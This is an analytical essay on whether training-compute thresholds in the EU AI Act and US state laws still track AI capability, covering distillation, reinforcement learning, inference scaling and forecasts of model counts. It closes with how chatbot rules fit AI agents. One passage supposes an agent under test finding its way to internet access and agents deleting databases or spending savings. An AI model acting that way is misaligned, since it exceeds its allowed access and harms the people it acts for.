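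The best defense of compute thresholds is that developers seldom use efficiency gains to reduce their compute. A laboratory that learns to train a model with a sixth of the compute usually spends the same budget, or a larger one, on a better model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1× a year. If efficiency also grows 3× a year, the leaders' effective compute grows about 12× a year, while that of a developer who stays under a fixed threshold grows only 3×. After three years, the leaders' raw compute alone has grown almost 70-fold. The largest runs should therefore still produce the most capable models, especially if large runs benefit more from each new method, and a compute threshold should still identify them.

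Erben and colleagues consider it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability with compute, because efficiency keeps improving. They recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

This argument supports using compute to identify the leading models, although GPT-5 shows that a ranking by compute can be wrong. It gives much weaker support to a fixed threshold. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 could have given real help to someone attacking a power grid. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2026 could give the same help. The existence of far better models elsewhere wouldn't by itself make the attack less damaging, though those models might improve the grid's defences if its operators used them.

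The two aims call for moving the threshold in opposite directions. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants governments to be able to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, and concludes that a threshold must come down once developers can train such a model below it. Erben and colleagues want to single out the leaders. Ansari reports that they would raise the EU's figure to 10^26 because growing training runs push ordinary models over the current one.

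Each time a government lowers the threshold, the rule covers smaller developers and smaller clusters of chips, which are harder to find and watch. Barnett expects that regulating through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

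## Capability that the training total leaves out

Most of the efficiency estimates above rely on published figures for training compute, which omit some of the computation that made the models capable. Epoch AI, which compiles many of these figures, counts pre-training and post-training but not supporting work such as generating synthetic data. Some gains that appear to come from better methods therefore come from uncounted computation, often done by another model. A regulator who used these figures to estimate capability could underestimate models that relied on such computation.

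The compute totals used in law have the same weakness. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute, so counting the main run captured nearly all of it. In a 2025 analysis written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI describes three issues that have since made the count less informative. A computing operation used to train a model to reason can add more capability than one used in pre-training. Developers also use compute for work outside both stages, such as distillation and reward models. And a released model's abilities depend partly on the compute and tools available when it is used. Google DeepMind has to comply with compute thresholds, so its writers have a stake in the issue, but outsiders can check most of their examples.

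Epoch doubts that legislators can keep up by moving the threshold from time to time, because developers are changing which kinds of computation produce capability, and nobody yet understands well how much each kind adds. Occasional updates could be enough if better pre-training methods were the only change.

### What a student model inherits

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Given the words "The hospital's backup generator runs on", a strong model might give 70% to "diesel", 20% to "gas" and small shares to other words. Ordinary training text contains only the word that somebody actually wrote, so a model learns that "diesel" was right this time and nothing about the alternatives. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger teacher. At each token, training reduces

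loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Each token provides more information than in ordinary training, so the student learns more from a given amount of its own compute.

A looser form of distillation uses only the teacher model's written answers, as training text for the student. Epoch classes this as synthetic data, but it is usually what companies mean when they accuse rivals of distillation.

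DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Developers now routinely distil models because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models.

Distilling a model uses computation in three steps: training the teacher model, running it to produce probabilities or text, and training the student model. The European Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total but includes computation used to run a model to generate training data that stays private. California's SB 53 counts only computation used on the model itself, so on an ordinary reading it excludes both training and running a separate teacher.

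New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, regardless of the number of operations. To the extent that the amended act uses California's definition, it, like California's law, does not count the compute used to train the frontier model.

### One student, three totals

Suppose a company trains a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on the outputs of a teacher that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student has 100 billion active parameters and the teacher has a trillion. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, the student trains on about 8.3 trillion tokens. The teacher wrote one trillion of them, and the company keeps that text private. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so writing the text took

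2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | What the total includes | Total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | The student's training | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| European Commission's guidelines | The student's training and the teacher's writing of private text | 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Teacher included | All of the above and the teacher's training | 2.07 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

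The student is the same model with the same abilities in every row, but the total under the last rule is about 41 times the total under the first.

The European result depends heavily on how the company used the teacher. If the teacher wrote ten candidate texts for each one kept, the discarded texts would count too. The teacher's writing would then take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the student's total to 2.5 × 10^25, well over the threshold. With these model sizes, the student crosses the threshold once the teacher has written more than 2.5 trillion tokens. If the same text were publicly accessible, the total would return to 5 × 10^24, although the student would have learned the same things from it.

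Distillation on the teacher's probabilities can take more compute. If the student copied them throughout its training, the teacher would have to process all 8.3 trillion tokens, which would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission exempts only the teacher's training and otherwise counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so this compute probably belongs in the total and would put the student over the threshold.

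New York's original clause would probably not have covered this student model, because 5 × 10^24 operations cost about $3.5 million at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used.

Including the teacher's training solves the problem for this student but makes many others look more capable than they are. A university group could train a small student with 10^22 operations for about $7,000 at the same prices. Under the last rule, that student would count as having used more than 2 × 10^26 operations and be subject to a frontier model's requirements, even if it could do little more than summarise legal documents. The European Commission can avoid this problem by designating capable students as having systemic risk whatever their totals, but it has to identify them first.

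The example also depends on everybody agreeing about which model was the teacher. Developers sometimes disclose this. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the UltraFeedback dataset drew on 17 models, many of them closed.

The facts are harder to establish when the teacher and student models belong to competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training. Account records can show that somebody collected the answers, but showing that a particular model learned from them would require access to the accused company's training data. Even that might not be enough, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. A regulator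 who wanted to count some of the teacher's compute toward the student's total would also need to know how much capability the student gained.

### Synthetic data and the models that mark the work

Generating synthetic data can use a large share of a developer's compute. For phi-4, it took the equivalent of about 25% of the model's pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI, which calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU includes this compute in a model's training total, but President Biden's order did not.

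Training compute is a poor guide to how much the data improve a model. The JRC study describes an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic problems and raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. The gains were narrow, since small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, but narrow gains matter for a law aimed at one dangerous ability.

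Models also prepare data in ways that hardly look like data generation. They grade web pages so that developers can discard the bad ones, or write worked solutions to mathematics problems. Moonshot AI used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It is unclear how much of this a developer has to count as synthetic data.

Counting the computation used to grade training data, at least, would barely affect the total. A model with a billion parameters that grades 100 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU's threshold. If Ho is right that better data explains much of recent progress, some of the most valuable computation adds little to the total, and counting it perfectly would change few classifications.

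The European Commission's guidelines exclude the training of reward models from the compute total, even though a reward model's quality limits what the main model can learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When no simple check exists, the scorer is often another trained model, called a reward model. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

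Epoch considers the omitted computation substantial because developers may generate millions of answers to build a reward model. But Epoch gives no figure for a leading model, so it is unclear whether counting that computation would move any model across a threshold.

### Why an operation in post-training can add more

European and Californian law both count reinforcement learning toward the training total, but the total is misleading because it weights every operation equally.

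By the end of pre-training, a model has seen trillions of tokens and learns little from a few more. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, 10% more pre-training compute adds about 0.016 points, while better methods added about 0.3 points a year. Reinforcement learning trains the pre-trained model to use what it already knows on problems with checkable answers. It probably adds so much per operation because it concentrates on the steps where the model was failing, such as planning a long solution or noticing a mistake. It also needs a strong base, because a model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no successful attempts to learn from.

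The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 10% to 71% in 8,000 training steps. Epoch estimates that this training used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch thinks OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute on the extra training, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. The o1 model also reasons at length before it answers, so part of its lead comes from computation during use. Both comparisons use mathematics and science questions, which suit reinforcement learning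 because they have definite answers. Much of hacking suits it too, because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. If one model used 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 9 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, a total of 9.9 × 10^24, and another used 1.5 × 10^25 for pre-training alone, only the second would be over the threshold. But if OpenAI's results are typical, the first would be much better at mathematics.

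This problem will grow if developers use more compute for post-training. The JRC study's figure of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and other leading developers of reasoning models had not published a comparable breakdown. Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. That pace cannot last long once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget, because each further tenfold increase would require nearly ten times as many chips. Reinforcement learning may also yield less per operation as the easy gains run out, which would bring its returns closer to those of pre-training.

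Some useful post-training takes so little compute that it would be negligible in any total. The research institute AllenAI used a method called direct preference optimisation to tune its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or one part in 80,000 of the model's training compute, and raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. They see this as a real limitation of compute as a measure.

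The rules also leave a gap when one company pre-trains a model and another does the reinforcement learning. R1's reinforcement learning would fall below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models on either of the estimates above. A company that applied the same reinforcement learning to another company's open model could therefore greatly improve the model's performance in mathematics without becoming its provider.

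### Computation after release

A model can also do better on a task when it uses more computation to answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) divides the methods into sequential and parallel scaling. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, trying steps and correcting them. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and the final answer is either the best attempt or the winner of a vote among them.

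A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer without long reasoning takes about 10^14 operations. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about 10^16, and a hundred such attempts take about 10^18. That is one ten-millionth of a 10^25 threshold, but a billion answers with that much reasoning would reach it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that using a leading model over its lifetime often takes more computation than training it.

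The value of repeated attempts depends on the task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker whose model finds a working exploit 2% of the time has an 87% chance of getting at least one in a hundred attempts, and can identify it by testing whether it works. A hundred attempts are much less useful to someone who wants instructions for growing a pathogen but cannot tell which answer is correct. Real attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds.

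Returns on inference compute also diminish. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues built a mathematical model of reasoning that reproduces a pattern seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time inference compute is multiplied by a given factor. Going from ten attempts to a hundred improves accuracy about as much as going from one to ten.

None of this counts toward the legal thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code of practice and finds that none of the three addresses inference. It suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. The paper offers this hundredfold reduction as an illustration and does not measure it. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1-high is evidence that the reduction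 can be substantial, but o1-high had both extra training and extra thinking, so the comparison can't show how much of one substitutes for the other.

Lawmakers had already faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill meant for the next generation of frontier models. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball judged that the bill probably would not have covered either o1-preview or o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

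Adding inference to the total would be difficult because, when a developer files its notification, nobody knows how long customers will run the model on each problem or how many attempts they will pay for. A customer can change both on the day of an attack. Erben and colleagues leave inference out because users make those decisions. Ansari would put duties on deployment instead. He warns that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does, and none of the 20 mechanisms he assesses would work against a state that ran the model itself.

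### Counting by default

Because there are so many borderline cases, Erben and colleagues propose that regulators stop listing the techniques that count. Regulators would instead count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, unless there was a clear reason to exclude it. In doubtful cases, computation would count if it updates the final parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

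AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, shows why it matters whether a training total includes the computation used to produce training data. During training, it searched through possible continuations before each move and then learned from the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while learning from the move took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The proposal counts the search because the positions it produced were suited to AlphaGo Zero at that moment and would have been much less useful to another system. Language-model developers now use similar loops, and a rule that already covers these loops would not need rewriting for each new version.

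The proposal excludes reusable synthetic text, which leads to an odd result in the example of the student and teacher. If the student learns from the teacher's text, its total is 5 × 10^24. If it learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout, the compute used to run the teacher counts, and the total is about 2.2 × 10^25. The proposal has a principle for treating the two cases differently, but that principle has little to do with how dangerous the student is.

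Default counting can also include the same work twice. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, uses another 10^24 to make each of two specialised versions, and then averages their parameters into one model. Adding the total training compute of each version, including the base model, gives 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold, although the company performed only 8 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would count a shared base only once.

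They treat models that a developer assembles from separately trained parts differently, counting only the largest part's training compute. If a mixture of experts combines ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, they would record 10^25 rather than the sum of 10^26, because combining models usually adds much less capability than the sum implies. They admit that a developer could exploit this by surrounding one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and would revisit the rule if that happened. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the combined weights, which closes that loophole but overstates what the merged model can do.

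The problem is harder to solve when the synthetic data comes from a third company's service. A developer that pays for answers from a closed model sees neither the chips nor the number of active parameters, so it cannot calculate how many operations were used to generate them. The service's owner could, but it has no duty to tell a customer and may not want to tell a rival. The European rule on private synthetic data already requires this calculation, so the developer can only guess. Excluding reusable synthetic data avoids the guess but ignores the data's contribution.

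To limit paperwork, the proposal would exempt operations from detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. That allowance is reasonable for measurement error, but it could also exempt the training that turns a model into a reasoning model. This training was about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1 and probably less for o1, so a regulator would have to know enough about it to ask.

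### Beyond the pre-training frontier

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that better accounting would not solve a deeper problem. He uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the level of capability that developers can reach by enlarging pre-training alone. Data may limit it sooner than chips do. Leading models have been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate puts the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion, so a few more generations of growth would use it up. If developers then find other ways to improve their models, laws triggered by very large training runs will target the wrong activity.

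Caputo argues that the whole method of supervision is at stake, because huge pre-training runs made the industry easy to watch. Only a few companies could afford them, the chips and electricity were hard to hide, and scaling laws gave some idea of what the runs would produce. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that governments will also find it harder to see a run's full size if developers learn to spread it across many data centres.

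The Commission's power to designate models does not fully solve this problem, because Caputo suspects that in practice officials rely on knowing which few companies to watch. If good reasoning methods let many more companies build highly capable models on ordinary base models, that knowledge would no longer be enough. Officials would then rely on the 10^25 threshold more than its status as a mere presumption suggests, just as it became less accurate.

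Part of his case is out of date. He doubted that the phrase "cumulative" compute could be read to cover reasoning models, but the Commission's guidelines, published a few months later, applied it to their training, though not to inference. His claim that pre-training was reaching its limits was disputed when he made it, and Epoch AI still expected the most capable models to come from the largest compute budgets. But his argument requires only that methods outside pre-training contribute a growing share of capability, which the results from o1 and R1 support.

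Caputo wants governments to require more transparency from developers and to monitor other inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms. He accepts that this is messier than counting operations in a few large training runs. With more companies to follow and more routes to a dangerous ability, regulators are more likely to miss dangerous models or burden many harmless ones.

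## How larger training runs bring ordinary models over a fixed threshold

Training runs keep getting larger, so more of them pass a fixed threshold every year. The threshold soon covers models whose capabilities were advanced when legislators set it but are now ordinary. Efficient training and distillation cause the opposite error, in which capable models fall below the threshold, and a single threshold can produce both errors at once.

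Training runs are growing because AI companies are spending more on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money pays for running models, but Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

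The formula for falling compute needs also shows how quickly a fixed threshold falls behind the frontier, if g is replaced with the yearly growth factor of the largest training run. At fivefold growth, a threshold set at the frontier is a factor of ten below it after ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years and a factor of a hundred below it after 2.9 years. The tenfold gap takes 1.7 years to open at fourfold growth and 1.3 years at sixfold.

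Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. It puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Gemini 1.0 Ultra's at about 5 × 10^25. The largest training run that Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. A model trained with 2% of that compute would reach the EU's threshold. The gap between the threshold and the largest run may be wider, because leading companies seldom publish their totals.

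### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models, and left out 2024 because that year's records looked incomplete.

A simple approach would be to draw a curve through past counts and extend it. Kumar and Manning instead projected how much computation the industry would have, then divided it among models of different sizes:

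1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth in the historical training data, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. Training of released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. The largest model of the year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
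4. The share of training compute that goes to models up to a given size follows A(m) = m^k, where m is a model's compute as a fraction of the largest model's and k is between 0.9 and 1.1.

With k = 1, models with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute account for 90% of total compute, and models with between a hundredth and a tenth account for 9%. The program then draws models at random from each size band until the band's compute is used up. Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

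| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives medians with 90% intervals. The first two counts are cumulative and grow faster over time. In the median forecast, 22 models cross the EU's threshold in 2025 and 48 cross it in 2028.

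The last column describes a frontier-linked threshold, one that moves with the largest training run so far. Set one order of magnitude below that run, it catches a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The count stays flat partly because of how the forecast works. Suppose the largest model takes a share s of the year's training compute T. Models within a factor of ten of it share about 0.9T, and a typical one uses sT/√10, so their number is roughly

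0.9T ÷ (sT/√10) ≈ 2.8/s.

T cancels, so the result depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on the size of budgets. If the largest model takes 20% of the compute, about 14 models can be near the frontier, and if it takes 5%, about 57 can. Kumar and Manning draw s from the same range in every forecast year, which makes a stable count almost inevitable. The historical counts are less steady, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

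Kumar and Manning's test of their forecast for the fixed thresholds gives little evidence of how accurate it will be for 2028, because they ran the model on 2020 to 2023 after fitting it to data from those same years. Every observed count fell inside the 90% intervals, which they call considerable evidence for the projections.

The forecast is much more sensitive to how companies divide compute between large and small models than to the growth rate. Giving 90% of the weight to the slower growth rate lowers the 2028 median from 165 models to 150. If small models get a much bigger share of compute than Epoch's database suggests (k between 0.5 and 0.7), the median rises to 359. This could well happen, because the database covers only notable models and misses many of the smaller ones. Kumar and Manning therefore treat their medians as closer to a lower bound.

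The number of regulated models could be lower or higher than these figures. Some models will never be on sale in Europe, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model can also acquire duties, and the forecast leaves such companies out.

### What the counts show so far

Epoch AI's latest full count appears to be from mid-2025. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that are probably below that level but might not be. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 such models by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, so 33 in mid-2025 is almost exactly on course. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. That is a little behind the forecast of seven by the end of 2025, though Grok 4 soon became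 the third.

This is an easy test, because a forecast has little time to go wrong in half a year. The count is also less certain than it looks. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision and gives no figure for eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where developers publish too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six models on the list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so much smaller errors could move them across the threshold.

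Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month after Kumar and Manning's forecast, projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The first two figures are close to Kumar and Manning's 7 and 24 for the same dates, but the third is well above their 47. Epoch bases its forecast on spending on the largest run and the number of notable models released each year, which it expects to grow by 18% annually. Both forecasts use the same database, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch's scenarios for 2027 range from 10 models to 80.

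The JRC study gives a far wider range. Erben and colleagues project the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models. They also use Epoch's data, but appear to extend the past counts directly with two different curves. Only four models had crossed 10^25 by the end of 2023, and 24 by the end of 2024. If that sixfold rise repeated each year, the count would reach 144 by the end of 2025 and 864 by the end of 2026. A straight line through the same two points would reach only 64 by the end of 2026.

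Kumar and Manning get a narrower range because every model in their forecast has to fit within a compute budget. The same constraint makes the top of the JRC range, 2,007 models, implausible. At 10^25 operations or more each, those models would need at least 2 × 10^28 operations. The notable models of 2023 used 1.35 × 10^26 in total, and if that figure grew 4.1-fold a year, all training from 2023 to the end of 2026 would come to about 1.2 × 10^28, which is too little to train that many. This is a rough check because the database omits some training, but a legislator can reasonably plan for dozens of models in 2026 and more than a hundred by 2028.

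### Reasons to lower the number and reasons to raise it

Erben and colleagues describe pressure to raise the threshold as more models cross it and to lower it as algorithms improve. They give two reasons for a higher threshold. First, society adapts, so an ability that is dangerous when new may become less so. For example, a model that finds software flaws gives an attacker less of an advantage over a hospital whose security staff can use a similar model to find and repair them. Second, regulators have limited staff, and lowering the threshold at all would greatly increase the number of models they oversee.

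A threshold that tracks capability soon differs widely from one that tracks the largest training runs. Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, and efficiency then improved threefold a year while the largest runs grew fivefold. By late 2026, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 to keep covering the same capability. To stay at the same distance from the frontier, it would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^27, almost 3,400 times as high. Lowering the threshold that far would also cover many more models, since at least 324 had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

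Erben and colleagues would apply the threshold to the frontier, the 10 to 20 most advanced models. As older abilities spread to cheaper models, they would rely mainly on other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort. They acknowledge that science can't settle the choice, because it depends on whether the law is meant to give early warning of new abilities or to control every model that has them.

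Adaptation is the weakest of their reasons for a higher threshold. It depends on hospitals and power companies improving their defences, which training compute doesn't measure. Staff capacity is a stronger reason, but it reflects the regulator's budget, not how dangerous a model is.

### The case for 10^26 in Europe

The JRC study recommends raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, on the grounds that the presumption now covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission has so far not made this change. The study was published in October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

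The higher threshold would have removed at least 23 of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have stayed, as would any of the eight models without a compute figure that turned out to have used enough compute. The presumption would no longer have covered GPT-4.5, which Epoch puts at 6.4 × 10^25, or probably Claude Sonnet 4, at a speculative 5 × 10^25. Both were recent models from leading laboratories.

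The gap would be more serious for models that get their ability from efficient training. Kimi K3 may be close to 10^25 FLOP, but it would almost certainly stay below 10^26. The same goes for a model that gets its ability from distillation or from a round of reinforcement learning that uses little compute. The Commission could still designate such models, as Erben and colleagues point out, but with a higher threshold it would have to find more of them by other means, because developers below the threshold would have no duty to notify it.

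A threshold of 10^26 would not keep the count within the study's intended range of 10 to 20 models for long either. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 7 models will have passed it by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027, so the count would be in range for only part of 2026. The study does recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. Because training compute is growing four- to fivefold annually, it recommends that each review allow for a doubling before the next.

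### What it costs to catch too many

The importance of over-inclusion depends on what the law requires of developers. The systemic-risk duties are a real expense for a frontier model, and some of them bring little benefit when applied to an older one. For example, guarding the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against theft achieves almost nothing, because anyone has been able to download them since 2024.

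If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they will use more than 300 times Llama's training compute by Llama's compliance deadline in August 2027. A company in this position may withdraw the old model, which would hurt customers who had built products on it.

The threshold affects fewer companies than models, however. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company that already runs evaluations and a reporting system for its best model can extend them to an older one fairly cheaply. The burden is heavier for a developer whose only large model has just passed 10^25, and more developers will be in that position as computation gets cheaper. A final training run of that size would cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028, based on the 2024 prices and rate of decline that Heim and Koessler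 cite.

The regulator's workload depends on how closely it examines each model. Suppose a team of specialists needs a month per model. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 32 models cross 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, so examining every one would take about three teams in 2026 and four in 2028. The EU can afford that if it can hire the people. At the top of the forecast, with 105 new models in 2028, it would need nine teams, and providers would still be filing incident reports on older models.

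A developer's right to contest the presumption suits ordinary models that cross a fixed threshold, because the comparison with the strongest models gets easier each time someone releases a stronger one. The right is less useful at notification. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer who notifies the Commission before training has no model to test, and suggest that it could argue from the design or function of existing models. Each request also uses staff time that the threshold was supposed to save. If 77 models are above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and only 20 belong there, the Commission could face 57 requests.

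Kumar and Manning mention that governments can reduce the load by taking some models out of the regime, as a higher threshold would, or by keeping them in with lighter duties and hiring more staff. Lighter duties look like the better choice for Europe, provided the Commission decides requests quickly. A developer caught by mistake knows its own model and has a strong incentive to provide evidence of the mistake, while the developer of a dangerous model just below a raised threshold has no such incentive to come forward.

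## Rules written for chatbots applied to AI agents

Compute thresholds classify models by how developers trained them, while other laws classify products by what they do. Many of those laws describe a conversation in which a person types or speaks and the system answers. An AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, may never hold a conversation. Such descriptions become outdated when companies start selling a different kind of product, rather than at a measurable rate.

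Rules written for conversation tend to rest on four assumptions, though few laws make all of them. One is that the AI is talking to a person. A coding agent can exchange thousands of messages overnight with test programs, code repositories and other agents, and nobody is there to read a notice that it is an AI.

Drafters also assumed that harm comes from what a system says. American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with a system that encourages suicide or lets a lonely user believe it is human, so they require crisis-line referrals and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. An agent can also do harm through its actions, such as deleting a database or spending someone's savings, even if every message it sends is polite and accurate.

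European law relies heavily on a third assumption, that a provider can state in advance what its system is for. The maker of a tool for screening job applications can do this, but the purpose of an agent with a web browser and an email account depends on what its user asks it to do each time.

Finally, rules written for chatbots assume that duties can wait until release. A chatbot that misbehaves in a laboratory mostly affects the staff, but an agent under test can damage other organisations if it has internet access or finds a way to get it.

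### Three systems under four laws

Suppose a regulator has to classify three products. The first is a companion app that remembers its users and chats with them about their lives. The second is a coding agent that takes tasks from another program, edits software on a company's servers and writes its reports to a log file. The third is a purchasing agent that emails a stranger selling a used van because its user asked it to find one.

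Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious or a law-enforcement exception applies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are final but not binding. They set out four conditions for the rule to apply: the product must be an AI system, and it must be intended to interact, to do so directly, and to do so with natural persons (human beings). An interaction is a two-way exchange in which the system responds to the person. The AI may start the exchange, and one message and one reply are enough.

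The companion app meets all four conditions, and the Commission lists AI companions among its examples. The coding agent isn't covered as long as it exchanges data only with other machines and its output isn't intended to reach a person. This exclusion is narrow because the people who instruct an agent also count. If an engineer can question the coding agent in a chat window, or if it answers comments from human reviewers, its provider has to comply.

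The rule covers the purchasing agent, which must tell the van's owner that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often can't know which people an agent will meet, so the European Commission expects them to build agents that identify themselves wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. If the user reads the agent's draft email and sends it herself, no notice is necessary, because the recipient is then dealing with her.

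California's trigger has a narrower aim but broad wording. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Operators must have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

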